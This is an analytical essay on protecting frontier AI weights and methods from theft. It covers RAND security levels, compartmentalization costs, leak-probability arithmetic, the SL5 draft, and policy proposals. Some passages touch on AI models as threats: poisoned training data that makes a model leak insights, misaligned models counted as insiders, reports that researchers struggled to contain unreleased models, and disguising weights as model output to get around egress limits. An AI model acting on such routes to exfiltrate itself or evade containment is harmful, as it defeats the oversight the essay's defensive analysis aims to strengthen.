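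It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI, but they have data from only three eras and chose the models and tests for each. Epoch AI's average gap rose slightly, from three months for 2023 to October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

### Why the gap says little about secrecy

These measurements start on the day a lab releases a model, but the lab was already using the methods before then. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, and they estimate a delay of about 114 days for a recent Anthropic model. A rival that matches a model six months after its release is therefore about ten to thirteen months behind the lab's own use of the methods, which is close to the delay Mansfield found in manufacturing.

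Most of the gap might also remain if there were no secrets at all. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. The computing power used to train leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a finding that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a fixed result about every eight months, nearly a threefold gain each year. Together these trends multiply the leader's effective computing power by 11 to 14 a year. At that pace, a lab that knew every method its leading rival used but had a tenth of the computing power would be about eleven months behind.

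The measured gap is shorter than that. Chinese labs may use their chips more efficiently, distillation may help them, or the tests may overstate their models' abilities. In any case, the calculation gives no clear reason to attribute any of the gap to secrecy. Even a lab that learned a new method on the day of its release would need time to train a model with it, and Epoch AI uses three months as an example.

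The gap between open and closed models also depends on differences in data and staff, and on decisions about what to release. If Alibaba keeps its best model closed, the gap widens even though no method has become more secret. A rival can also match a model's scores by a different route without learning the original method. The gap therefore shows how long a leading product stays ahead, but only roughly indicates how long any one insight stays secret.

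### How fast a stolen method loses its advantage

The eight-month figure comes from an analysis of language models by Ho and colleagues (2024), who gave a range of 5 to 14 months. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues removed known improvements from models one at a time to find out where the gains had come from. For small models, the improvements together accounted for less than a hundredfold gain between 2012 and 2023, a small fraction of what the earlier estimate implies.

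Most of the missing gain came from the switch to the transformer, whose advantage over older designs grows with the amount of computing power. Including it, Gundlach and colleagues could explain a nearly 7,000-fold gain for the largest models. Small models improved much more slowly, gaining a hundredfold over eleven years, which means the computing power they needed halved about every 20 months.

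These rates allow a rough estimate of how long a stolen method stays useful. Suppose the method lets the thief reach a given result with a quarter of the computing power others need. Suppose also that others keep finding better methods that replace the stolen one, and that the thief learns nothing more from the victim. If the computing power others need halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2.8 in a year, so the thief's fourfold advantage shrinks to 1.4 after a year and disappears after 16 months.

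| Advantage when stolen | After 1 year, 8-month halving | After 2 years, 8-month halving | After 1 year, 20-month halving | After 2 years, 20-month halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | None | None | 1.3 times | None |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | None | 2.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 10 times | 3.5 times | 1.25 times | 6.6 times | 4.4 times |

The calculation assumes that new methods make the stolen one obsolete, but some work alongside it. For example, a better way of choosing training data helps a lab with or without a stolen network design, so it does not reduce the design's value. The thief then keeps the full advantage until others discover the same design or a better one. The transformer is so fundamental that it would have given Google an advantage for years if Google had kept it secret and nobody else had found it.

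The two estimates also imply different things about who benefits from a theft. If the largest gains appear only at very large scale, a thief with little computing power will get much less from a stolen design than a rival that can afford a huge training run.

### Which insights are worth guarding

Most improvements are too small to justify strict secrecy. A trick that cuts training costs by a tenth is worth about five weeks of general progress at the eight-month rate, so it does not justify a secrecy rule that delays the lab's own researchers by longer than that.

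Anything users can observe also doesn't stay secret for long. After release, a lab can protect only the details, and o1's stayed secret for about four months.

The methods most worth protecting give a large advantage, leave no trace in the model's answers and take many expensive experiments to find. Examples would be a network design that works better only at great scale, or a way to keep a very large training run from failing. Rivals with a tenth of the computing power cannot repeat all the experiments. Records of what failed also deserve protection because they can spare rivals the same experiments. DeepSeek's list of unsuccessful approaches, for example, could have saved its competitors months of work. Such insights may stay useful for a year or two, and occasionally much longer.

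Weights also lose value over time. If free models match a leading model within four to eight months, a thief who takes a year to steal and deploy the weights may gain little. The exceptions are abilities in which free models are further behind, and models the lab has not released.

An insight with a short useful life is also less likely to leak while it still matters. At the middle value of p, a team of 500 has about a 3% chance of a fatal leak during the eight months in which a modest insight is useful, compared with 14% over three years. The insights most worth guarding stay useful longest, so a growing lab is most likely to lose them while they still have value.

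## What security experts say protection would require

A growing lab can lower the risk of losing its secrets only as far as its staff can work under the protection required. RAND's studies of model weights and of algorithmic insights each describe five levels of protection, one for each grade of attacker from OC1 to OC5.

### How the experts reached their ratings

RAND interviewed 32 people for its study of model weights. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two specialists in insider threats.

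The experts scored 38 methods of attack from 1 (hardly feasible) to 5 (highly feasible) for each grade of attacker, though most commented on fewer than half of the methods. The researchers adjusted the scores over several rounds of feedback and in workshops, and disregarded any opinion that a real attack had already proved wrong. They then sorted security measures into five levels, SL1 to SL5. In general, a measure against an attack belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for criminals, insiders and weaker attackers but higher for foreign governments, so a lab can ignore those eight until it decides to defend against foreign governments.

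Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a similar procedure for algorithmic insights. Ten of their twenty experts met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. They compared the experts' views on how feasible each attack was with their views on how well a lab could prevent it, and used the gaps to adjust the levels, called ISL1 to ISL5.

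Ratings like these are useful for finding weaknesses, since a lab that lacks a measure nearly every expert considers basic probably has a problem. But the ratings cannot show how often a lab at a given level would lose its secrets, because they come from expert judgment rather than a count of attacks on labs at that level. The scores in the first study also assume a victim with SL1 defenses, so they describe the danger to an ordinary technology company before it has improved its security.

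The second study takes its framework from the first, and the two studies share two authors. Their agreement that insiders are a leading risk is therefore weaker confirmation than the same agreement between independent studies would be.

The average ratings are least informative about the highest levels because the experts disagreed so widely. In the study of weights, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

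### The levels for weights

Each level includes all the measures below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates, a log of who opens sensitive files |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; encryption whenever they move; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard; approval by several people; decoy files; two independent layers of defense |
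| SL4 | Most operations by leading states | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of the weights even while the model runs; vetting of investors; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by leading states | No network connection except for serving customers; supervision of everyone who enters; suppliers limited to the lab itself or extremely reliable sources; eight independent layers |

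RAND worded its top security level, SL5, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and expected that a lab would need help from the national security community to reach it.

Defending against leading states takes more layers because these states stockpile software flaws that nobody else has found. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each layer and the layers fail independently, the chance of getting through two is 4%, and the chance of getting through four is 0.16%. These figures don't apply if one system administrator has the keys to all four layers, because the layers then don't fail independently.

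Strength in one area also can't make up for weakness in another. A lab with excellent encryption can still lose its weights if someone leaves a second copy on a less protected machine. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND regarded them as one of the biggest risks to a lab at that level.

The experts disagreed most about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. RAND's suggested compromise is to give more people access through restricted software that lets them run experiments on a model without being able to read out the weights. Interpretability researchers would be hard to accommodate because they study what happens inside a model and need to see much more than its answers.

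### A two-terabyte file and a one-page recipe

A lab can keep weights on a few servers, authorize only a few people to use them, and limit how fast data leaves. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out only one gigabyte a day, a thief who used the entire allowance unnoticed would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to copy them. Rounding the weights to shrink the file to a quarter of its size would cut this to 500 days, which is still much longer than the four to eight months that free models have recently taken to match the leading ones.

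An algorithmic insight that fits on one page takes up about three kilobytes, so under the same limit it would get out in about a quarter of a second. If the lab cut the limit by a factor of 1,000, getting the page out would take a little over four minutes.

The limit is much harder to apply to a model that serves the public. If 100 million people each receive 1,000 tokens of text a day, the servers send out about 400 gigabytes daily. A thief who could disguise the weights as ordinary answers would need only five days' worth of that traffic. The size of the weights file therefore protects unreleased models and research copies better than popular products.

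This may explain part of the "heated debate" that RAND reported. Some experts thought output limits were incredibly useful and would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would do that work great harm. Anthropic has tried such limits, and its *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that restrict the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights.

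### The levels for insights

The workshop on insights added six methods of attack to the earlier list. An attacker can draw information out of an employee in conversation, learn it from a former employee, watch the building from outside, plant surveillance inside it, or read a screen over someone's shoulder. An attacker can also poison training data so that a model later collects and leaks insights. Most of these methods need no access to the lab's network, which is why the levels for insights restrict people's behavior much more than the levels for weights do.

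| Level | Main additions for insights |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Monitoring for intruders on the network and key computers; private AI tools for internal tests |
| ISL2 | Sharing only with the teams that need to know; exit procedures for departing staff; channels for whistleblowers |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with codewords and separate confidentiality agreements; labels on files that software enforces; no personal devices for research; monitoring for unusual behavior |
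| ISL4 | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; two-person access to the most sensitive material; travel approval; remote work only from approved fixed sites; searches at the exit |
| ISL5 | Physically isolated buildings; one top compartment per person; government-style clearances; no remote work; possibly living quarters on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect a lab to first protect its weights suitably and then add these measures, but the security levels for weights and insights need not match. A lab might protect its weights at SL4 and its insights at ISL2 if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

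One ISL4 measure is the canary trap, in which the lab gives different people slightly different versions of a document. If a training recipe turns up elsewhere with a particular altered setting, the lab knows whose copy leaked. The drawback is that a researcher may use the false setting in an expensive experiment.

The experts agreed that a lab could not protect insights without compartments. They also agreed on most of ISL1 and ISL2, which are mostly good practices that many companies already follow. But the panel was better qualified to judge threats than to judge how protections would affect research. It included four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in human intelligence, but only one participant had expertise in AI research.

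### One researcher's question at each level

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company. Its training team has a recipe for building a model with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on another team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data mix so that her team can decide what to collect next.

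Suppose a company doesn't compartmentalize information. An employee asks a colleague about a training recipe, and the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. She downloads it to her laptop. An intruder who gets into any one of those accounts gets the recipe, and nobody can work out afterwards how many copies exist.

| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an intruder on her side gains |
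|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the training team's files herself | The recipe, and every other team's insights |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the training team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's work and the summary |
| ISL3 | The summary passes through a logged channel between compartments | The same, but requests to several compartments set off an alert |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The same, even with control of every server in her compartment; a leaked copy can be traced to its recipient |
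| ISL5 | Staff who cannot read the contents forward her request, and the answer arrives on a removable drive | The same, and each further compartment takes a separate human or physical operation |

The biggest change for an intruder with one stolen login comes between ISL1 and ISL2, where the intruder can no longer get the recipe. ISL2 relies mainly on managers' habits, so it requires few resources but fails whenever a helpful colleague sends too much information. The higher levels make the boundary between the two teams increasingly hard to get around.

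The example makes compartments look more effective because the intruder is always on Dr. Chen's side of that boundary. A spy on the training team, like Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, could memorize the recipe at any security level. ISL5's clearances and travel limits would make such a spy harder to place, and its compartments would stop the spy from collecting other teams' secrets.

The summary could also reveal more than intended. A description of which data makes the recipe work best may give someone who understands the field a strong hint about the recipe. Someone on the training team has to judge what is safe to include without knowing what a rival has already worked out.

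### What compartments cost

Dr. Chen can get her question answered at every level, but at ISL1 she could also read the recipe and notice something nobody had thought to tell her. Tighter restrictions can prevent such discoveries, and Leo Szilard thought the Manhattan Project had lost one this way. Each approval also takes time, and by ISL5 a question that once took a single message needs administrators, two researchers, a security officer and a courier.

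Teams that cannot see each other's records may repeat the same failed experiments. In AI research, this wastes scarce computing power as well as people's time. Mistakes can also go uncorrected for longer when only a few colleagues are allowed to check the work.

Strict compartments can also hide misconduct. They would have kept Frederic Whitehurst from discovering the failings of the FBI's laboratory. An AI lab could hide or overlook an unsafe training practice if only the people responsible know about it. The whistleblower channels at ISL2 help only people who can see that something is wrong.

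At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include reviews of employees' publications and social media, and a duty to disclose relationships that might expose the employee to coercion. ISL5 would limit some insights to people cleared by a single country, with no routine sharing with foreign staff. Because labs recruit worldwide, this could exclude leading researchers from their own projects, and some would probably leave for a competitor with looser rules.

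Experts at the workshop disagreed sharply about whether the benefits justify such costs, though both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be very expensive. Disagreement over physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielding against radio signals, partly reflected professional background. Several experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential against foreign states.

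People who agree about the threat and about how much compartments would slow research can still disagree about whether to use them, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 500 people know an insight that stays useful for two years, and compartments would reduce that number to 50. Let p be the yearly chance that any one person causes a leak that ends the lab's exclusive use of the insight. For each value of p, the lab can calculate how much exclusive use compartments would save on average and how large a slowdown in research would cancel that gain.

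| p | Exclusive use saved over two years | Slowdown that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per million | About 3 days | 0.5% |
| 100 per million | About 1 month | 4% |
| 1,000 per million | Nearly 8 months | 32% |

These three values span the range estimated from the records of spies and leakers. At the middle value, compartments that slow research by 10% do more harm than good, and at the top value they are clearly worthwhile. The calculation treats a month's exclusive use of one method as equal to a month of all the lab's research. This overstates the benefit of protecting one method, but the same rules might protect a dozen at once.

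A lab can reduce the disruption to research by limiting only the few methods most worth guarding to staff who need them, which would affect far fewer conversations than strict rules for all research.

### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to write a standard that labs could implement to reach the highest security level, SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft, and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings, more secure chips and a system for vetting staff. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

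The standard is mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating AI research. Such a lab's best model might be worth more as a researcher inside the company than as a product. If the model served no customers, the lab could disconnect it from the outside world, which would remove the main obstacle to tightly limiting outgoing data.

Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no outside connections. The weights and the machines that run them sit inside it in "weight enclaves," each confined to a single building. An enclave runs only code that the lab has tested and digitally signed, and nobody may write and run programs there interactively. Hardware limits how much data can leave, so stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile even if nobody noticed. Larger transfers have to be made on encrypted drives. To reduce the amount of data sent out, a model could discard its intermediate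 reasoning inside the enclave and send only its conclusions.

Experiments run outside the enclaves but still on the disconnected network, which gives researchers and AI agents more freedom to try new code. The data limit around the weights therefore does little to protect algorithmic insights. Their protection depends on the outer network and on the rules for people and buildings.

The rules for people and buildings resemble those for government rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. The secure areas have no windows unless a safety code requires them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. People enter through double doors that let in one person at a time. Staff fall into five grades based on what they can access. Only those in the top grade may enter without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

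The draft leaves some difficult problems open. A private company may not be able to vet its staff well enough without government help. Nobody knows whether a lab can protect long-distance connections against a leading state. If it can't, it would need to move large amounts of data on physical drives, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. Existing methods for detecting poisoned training data don't work reliably against sophisticated attackers. Today's AI chips also fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection.

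Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, are among the contributors acknowledged in the draft. The draft states that being listed does not imply endorsement, and neither company has committed to the standard by taking part.

A lab could also need SL5 before the necessary buildings and chips are ready. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might build its own successor within a year or two.

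### What the labs have promised

Most large developers now have a written safety policy that mentions model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found measures for securing them in 11 companies' policies by August 2025. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers commit to protecting weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

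Anthropic's policy is the most detailed of those described here, and it shows that a company can weaken its promises as well as strengthen them. Its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, do not correspond exactly to RAND's scale. In October 2024, Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3, which included clearance levels for staff, temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval, and fake weights to trap intruders. The plans also covered algorithmic insights, through compartments for training techniques.

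In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. By Anthropic's definition, a sophisticated insider is someone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process weights. The standard therefore does not cover theft by the employees best placed to steal weights. Anthropic says the more than 100 security controls it put in place for ASL-3 are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers.

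Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, keeps the ASL-3 protections and separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For the industry, it recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for any model that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own, because competitors with weaker protections might then determine how fast AI develops.

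For automated research, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development, and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behavior by people and models. The company describes the targets in its safety roadmaps as public goals, not hard commitments. It also recommends controls that would bind even a company's chief executive, which goes further than most of the measures in RAND's levels.

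The other leading labs have published less. Google DeepMind's framework recommends security from about SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model can do. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" capability level, even one the company never releases. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside analysis, points out that the details of those safeguards are vague or missing. An internal model could also be more dangerous than any publicly available model without reaching the "Critical" threshold.

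Labs have begun to see the models themselves as a security threat. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest disclosures, links changes in the section on weight security to a British government test in July, in which AI models with their usual safeguards removed took action against real targets on the internet. The SL5 draft also counts a misaligned model as a kind of insider, but leaves most measures specific to that threat to later versions.

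### Where outsiders think the labs stand

Outside estimates put the leading labs between SL2 and SL3, with some disagreement.

| Source | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* | Apparently 2025 | OpenAI slightly above SL2; Google DeepMind at SL2 |
| *Closing the AI Security Gap* | 2026, after April | Frontier companies broadly at SL3 |

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* calls its rating of OpenAI a guess, because the company had not said which attackers it could stop. It finds Google DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 entirely credible, but considers that level too low for the models of the time. xAI claimed that a motivated attacker without state backing could not steal its critical model information, and the paper finds this very implausible.

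The later estimate might mean that the labs improved, or equally that its author is more generous, since *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives no evidence for the SL3 rating and also describes Anthropic's recent security lapses as signs of a low baseline. It does identify two measures at Anthropic that meet SL4 or come close: company computers run only approved software, and the network limits how much data can leave. SL4 would require hardware to enforce the data limit, so that an intruder who controlled the software could not switch it off.

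A lab could resolve some of this uncertainty by letting independent testers try to steal a dummy file the size of its weights, then publishing the result. SL4 already calls for repeated automated and manual attempts to extract the weights. A successful theft would show that the lab's rating was too high, though a failed attempt would not prove that a foreign intelligence service would also fail.

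Both estimates are mainly about weights. For insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say only that many companies have probably already adopted the ISL1 and ISL2 measures or should want to. So a lab that has reached SL3 for its weights may still be at ISL2 for its training methods, and ISL2 is not designed to stop an insider.

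## Plans that depend on secrecy

Several plans for developing advanced AI assume that a lab or government can keep its weights or methods from rivals, but the plans require very different amounts of secrecy. If 300 people have to protect a technical lead for six months, their exposure is 150 person-years. A five-year program that 5,000 people know about has an exposure of 25,000 person-years.

| What could cause the leak | 300 people, six months | 5,000 people, five years |
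|---|---|---|
| Insiders, p = 10 per million | 0.15% | 22% |
| Insiders, p = 100 per million | 1.5% | 92% |
| Insiders, p = 1,000 per million | 14% | Nearly 100% |
| Insiders at 100 per million, plus an average of one successful outside attack every 20 years | 4% | 94% |
| Insiders at 100 per million, plus an average of one every two years | 23% | 99% |

Better network security helps a small, short project most, because outside attackers can account for nearly all of its risk. In the large program, insiders alone make a leak very likely at the middle value of p, so stopping every outside attack would barely improve the odds of keeping the secret. To improve them much, its managers would have to tell fewer people or finish sooner.

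### Spending a lead on safety

The best-known argument for guarding a lead is in *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, after OpenAI had dismissed him. He thought that by about 2027 companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any mental work a person can, and that such systems would then take over AI research. He argued that a lead of one to two years would let the United States pause during that period, perhaps for six months, to make sure the new systems did what people intended, while a lead of one or two months would force it to race.

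Aschenbrenner wanted labs to protect their methods immediately, because those methods would go into every later model. Weights would matter most once a model could do AI research. A country that stole such a model could automate its own research the same day, even if it had been far behind.

He believed that thousands of people had access to the most important methods but that only dozens needed the details. If 50 people kept those details for two years, the chance of a fatal leak would be 1% at the middle value of p and about 10% at the highest. He pointed to trading firms, which stay profitable even though an employee could explain their strategies to a competitor in an hour. The comparison is encouraging, but it may leave out firms that closed after losing their strategies, and few intelligence agencies make stealing trading strategies a priority.

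Aschenbrenner was partly right. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months, and he named reinforcement learning as a likely source of them. Seven months later, DeepSeek published a working method for training reasoning models. But the company apparently relied on its own experiments, so better security at OpenAI would probably not have prevented this.

It is also unclear whether secrecy could produce a two-year lead. Rivals seem to be about ten to thirteen months behind the leading labs' own use of their methods. This gap is near the bottom of the range Aschenbrenner wanted, and differences in computing power could explain most of it.

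Aschenbrenner replies to people who worry about slower research that the country would be better off keeping 90% of its pace than having everything stolen. No single lab will accept a 10% slowdown while its competitors refuse, so he wants all of them to accept it together. This is a good argument for common rules, but it assumes that rivals would otherwise get everything at once. At the middle value of p, compartments that slow research by 10% hurt a lab more than they help it. They are worthwhile only if spying is far more common than that value implies, as he believes.

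### The AI 2027 forecast

In *Security Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimates how much more common it might be. The forecast accompanies AI 2027, a detailed fictional scenario in which an American company automates AI research during 2027 while racing a Chinese rival. Dean counts the employees who can see more than a tenth of each month's most valuable 20 kilobytes (about seven pages of text) of sensitive information.

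| Date in the scenario | Employees with access | Employees passing information to China |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1,000 | 5 |
| December 2025 | 1,500 | 10 |
| December 2026 | 2,000 | 20 |
| April 2027 | 300 | 3 |
| August 2027 | 200 | 1 |
| December 2027 | 100 | 0 |

Dean based the starting share of 0.5% on the number of spies among the Manhattan Project's thousand most important workers, and expected it to double to 1% as China tried harder. Historical records of spies support a much lower share. If a typical spy is active for two years, keeping the share at 1% requires about 5,000 new spies per million employees a year, five times the top of the range for p.

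A poll of about ten people at a security forecasting session in January 2025 was almost as pessimistic. On average, they gave a 51% chance that 200 leading researchers in an American government project would include at least one foreign spy or coerced person, even after screening. For a Chinese project, the figure was 32%. If each researcher is equally likely to be compromised, the American figure implies a 66% chance for a team of 300 and 16% for a team of 50. Ten people's guesses are weak evidence, but the records of known spies are also a limited guide, because they mostly concern ordinary clearance holders and a foreign service would try much harder to recruit someone in such a project.

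In the scenario, China steals the American company's best model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and helps the company improve its security, but reaching SL5 takes about a year. Meanwhile, AI systems do more of the research, and the company cuts the number of people with access from 2,000 to 100. Limiting access this much would be an advantage for a lab that automated its research, since no lab today could develop a leading model with so few people. The other 1,900 would still remember the methods they had learned, but those methods would soon be out of date because research in the scenario moves so quickly.

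The forecast has held up fairly well so far. Dean expected the leading American company to have about level 3 security for its weights and level 2 for its methods in December 2026, which is close to what outsiders now estimate.

### One government project

Aschenbrenner and many others think only a government could protect such work from a leading state. In 2024, a US congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

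Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. They recommended that such a project have new data centers in remote places, a faster and more thorough clearance process, and intelligence operations against foreign AI programs. They concluded that even a "perfect fortress" would not work without those operations. They also advised the government to assume that China already knows every algorithmic secret that American labs have.

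Much of the evidence that labs' secrets leak comes from anonymous interviews, so outsiders can't check it. But the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't disprove leaks, because a shortage of computing power could hold Chinese labs back even if they knew every method.

A government can imprison people who leak, investigate employees' finances and families, and use what its spies learn about foreign attackers. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists reported concerns that many labs still had the security of a startup or a university department. But governments lose secrets too. Aschenbrenner's own examples of successful espionage include the theft of 22 million clearance files from the US government. Money might not make up for a late start. At a workshop in November 2024, 15 of 27 respondents doubted that even a budget of more than $100 billion could bring a whole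 AI project up to SL5 within six months.

Merging the labs could also make a single leak reveal more. Suppose three labs each have 500 people who know that lab's methods, and p is at its middle value. Over three years, each lab has a 14% chance of a fatal leak, and the chance that all three lose their methods is about 0.3%. If the government combines the labs and all 1,500 people know everything, the chance of losing all three labs' methods at once is 36%. Compartments inside the merged project could lower that risk, but the government would have to maintain the separation that now results from competition between the labs.

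*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organization Forethought, reaches a similarly mixed conclusion about security. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it might employ more people and would attract stronger attacks sooner. Forethought thinks a single project would probably do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. It tentatively concludes that such a project would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. It adds that the government could instead give several companies the same protection, or require it of them.

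Recruitment would be difficult too. A senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading labs were born abroad. Vetting each one could take months or years, and some might fail only because investigators could not check their records. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball's prediction that top engineers would join a startup rather than move to rural North Dakota. RAND's Sella Nevo replied in the same article that the strictest rules would apply only to small groups working directly with the weights. That is true of weights, but protecting methods from the same attackers would restrict many more researchers.

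### Is AI like a bomb project?

Some critics reject the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Bombers depend on electricity, steel and computers, but governments don't try to keep those entire industries secret. They protect only the last few steps, such as the design of the aircraft, and buy the rest from ordinary companies. If AI is a general-purpose input like these, the military can protect its own applications and let the market supply the models.

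The size of the AI industry is a reason to doubt that a government project could keep the technology secret. *Soft Nationalization* puts private investment in frontier AI at more than $1 trillion and the number of participants in the tens of thousands, and expects the government to gain influence over the labs gradually instead of merging them. Unlike the developers of the atomic bomb, AI companies also make money by giving the public access to their technology. Harris and Harris suggest paying investors from sales of any products that a government project could safely release, but each product would give outsiders some access to the technology.

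Aschenbrenner's side can answer that a stolen model may need very few further steps. Someone who steals a steel recipe still has to design the bomber, but a stolen model that can do AI research will help its new owner build the next model. The labs' behavior supports this. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic relied heavily on an unreleased model for coding, long independent tasks and producing data. AI can therefore be a general industry in most respects and still include a few models that should be protected as closely as a bomb.

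Political support for a merger is uncertain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said it might be better if building AGI were a government project, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Others firmly oppose the idea, including the R Street Institute in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Models that never leave the lab

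Companies may keep their most dangerous models to themselves even without a government project. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and that researchers had struggled to contain or control them in tests.

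Labs also have options between releasing a model and withholding it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026, OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first. The company could also sell a model's results, such as a design for a new material, without letting customers query the model directly.

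The company can disclose that such a model exists, but it must prevent anyone from copying the weights and prevent outsiders from using the model without permission. Keeping the model off the public internet makes both easier and prevents rivals from distilling it, because they can't query it.

If 50 people can copy the weights, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights within a year is 0.5% at the middle value of p and 5% at the highest. But thousands of employees may use the model, and an intruder who takes over one of their accounts could use it too, without copying the weights.

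The model itself may be a greater danger. Mills links the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 to unreleased models, so keeping models internal did not protect outsiders from them. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

A leak of the weights would be hard to contain, as Meta found with LLaMA. Anyone with a copy can remove the model's safeguards, and the company can't switch that copy off. The company therefore has to keep the weights secret until defenders are ready for the model or other developers have released something equally capable, which would end the benefit of secrecy. Recent gaps between developers suggest that a matching release could take about a year, or longer if the other leading labs also stop releasing their best models.

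Mills's article shows that employees guard some kinds of secrets better than others. If half of the two dozen sources worked at the two companies, and the companies had about 12,000 employees between them, then roughly 1,000 per million spoke to a reporter for a single story. This matches the top of the annual range for fatal leaks. None of these sources is known to have revealed weights or training methods, so a company should expect employees to leak how dangerous its models are much more often than how it trained them.

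### Withholding dangerous results

A researcher can also withhold a single finding. In 1940, Enrico Fermi found that graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be useful in a nuclear reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A few months later, the German physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work. The German program turned to heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner argues that Fermi's result would have exposed the mistake and that withholding it doomed the German effort.

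Some historians, however, think that German officials learned that impurities had spoiled Bothe's graphite but still considered pure graphite too expensive. American silence also alerted the Soviet Union, because Georgy Flerov noticed the missing papers and warned Stalin. But very few people had to keep Fermi's secret, and Germany could have avoided a serious error if it had known the one number he withheld.

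In AI, a hazardous result might be a reliable way to remove a model's safeguards or a test that shows which questions help most in designing a weapon. Withholding such a result works best when someone can fix the problem. For example, Nicholas Carlini's team warned OpenAI and Google before publishing its method for extracting part of a model. If 20 people keep a finding like this secret for three months, that adds up to five person-years, and the chance of a fatal leak is 0.05% at the middle value of p.

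Withholding a finding works less well when nobody can fix the problem. Ten people could keep a finding secret for ten years with only a 1% chance of leaking it, but someone else would probably discover it long before then, as happened with GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography. Withholding it also prevents other safety researchers from checking the result or working on a remedy.

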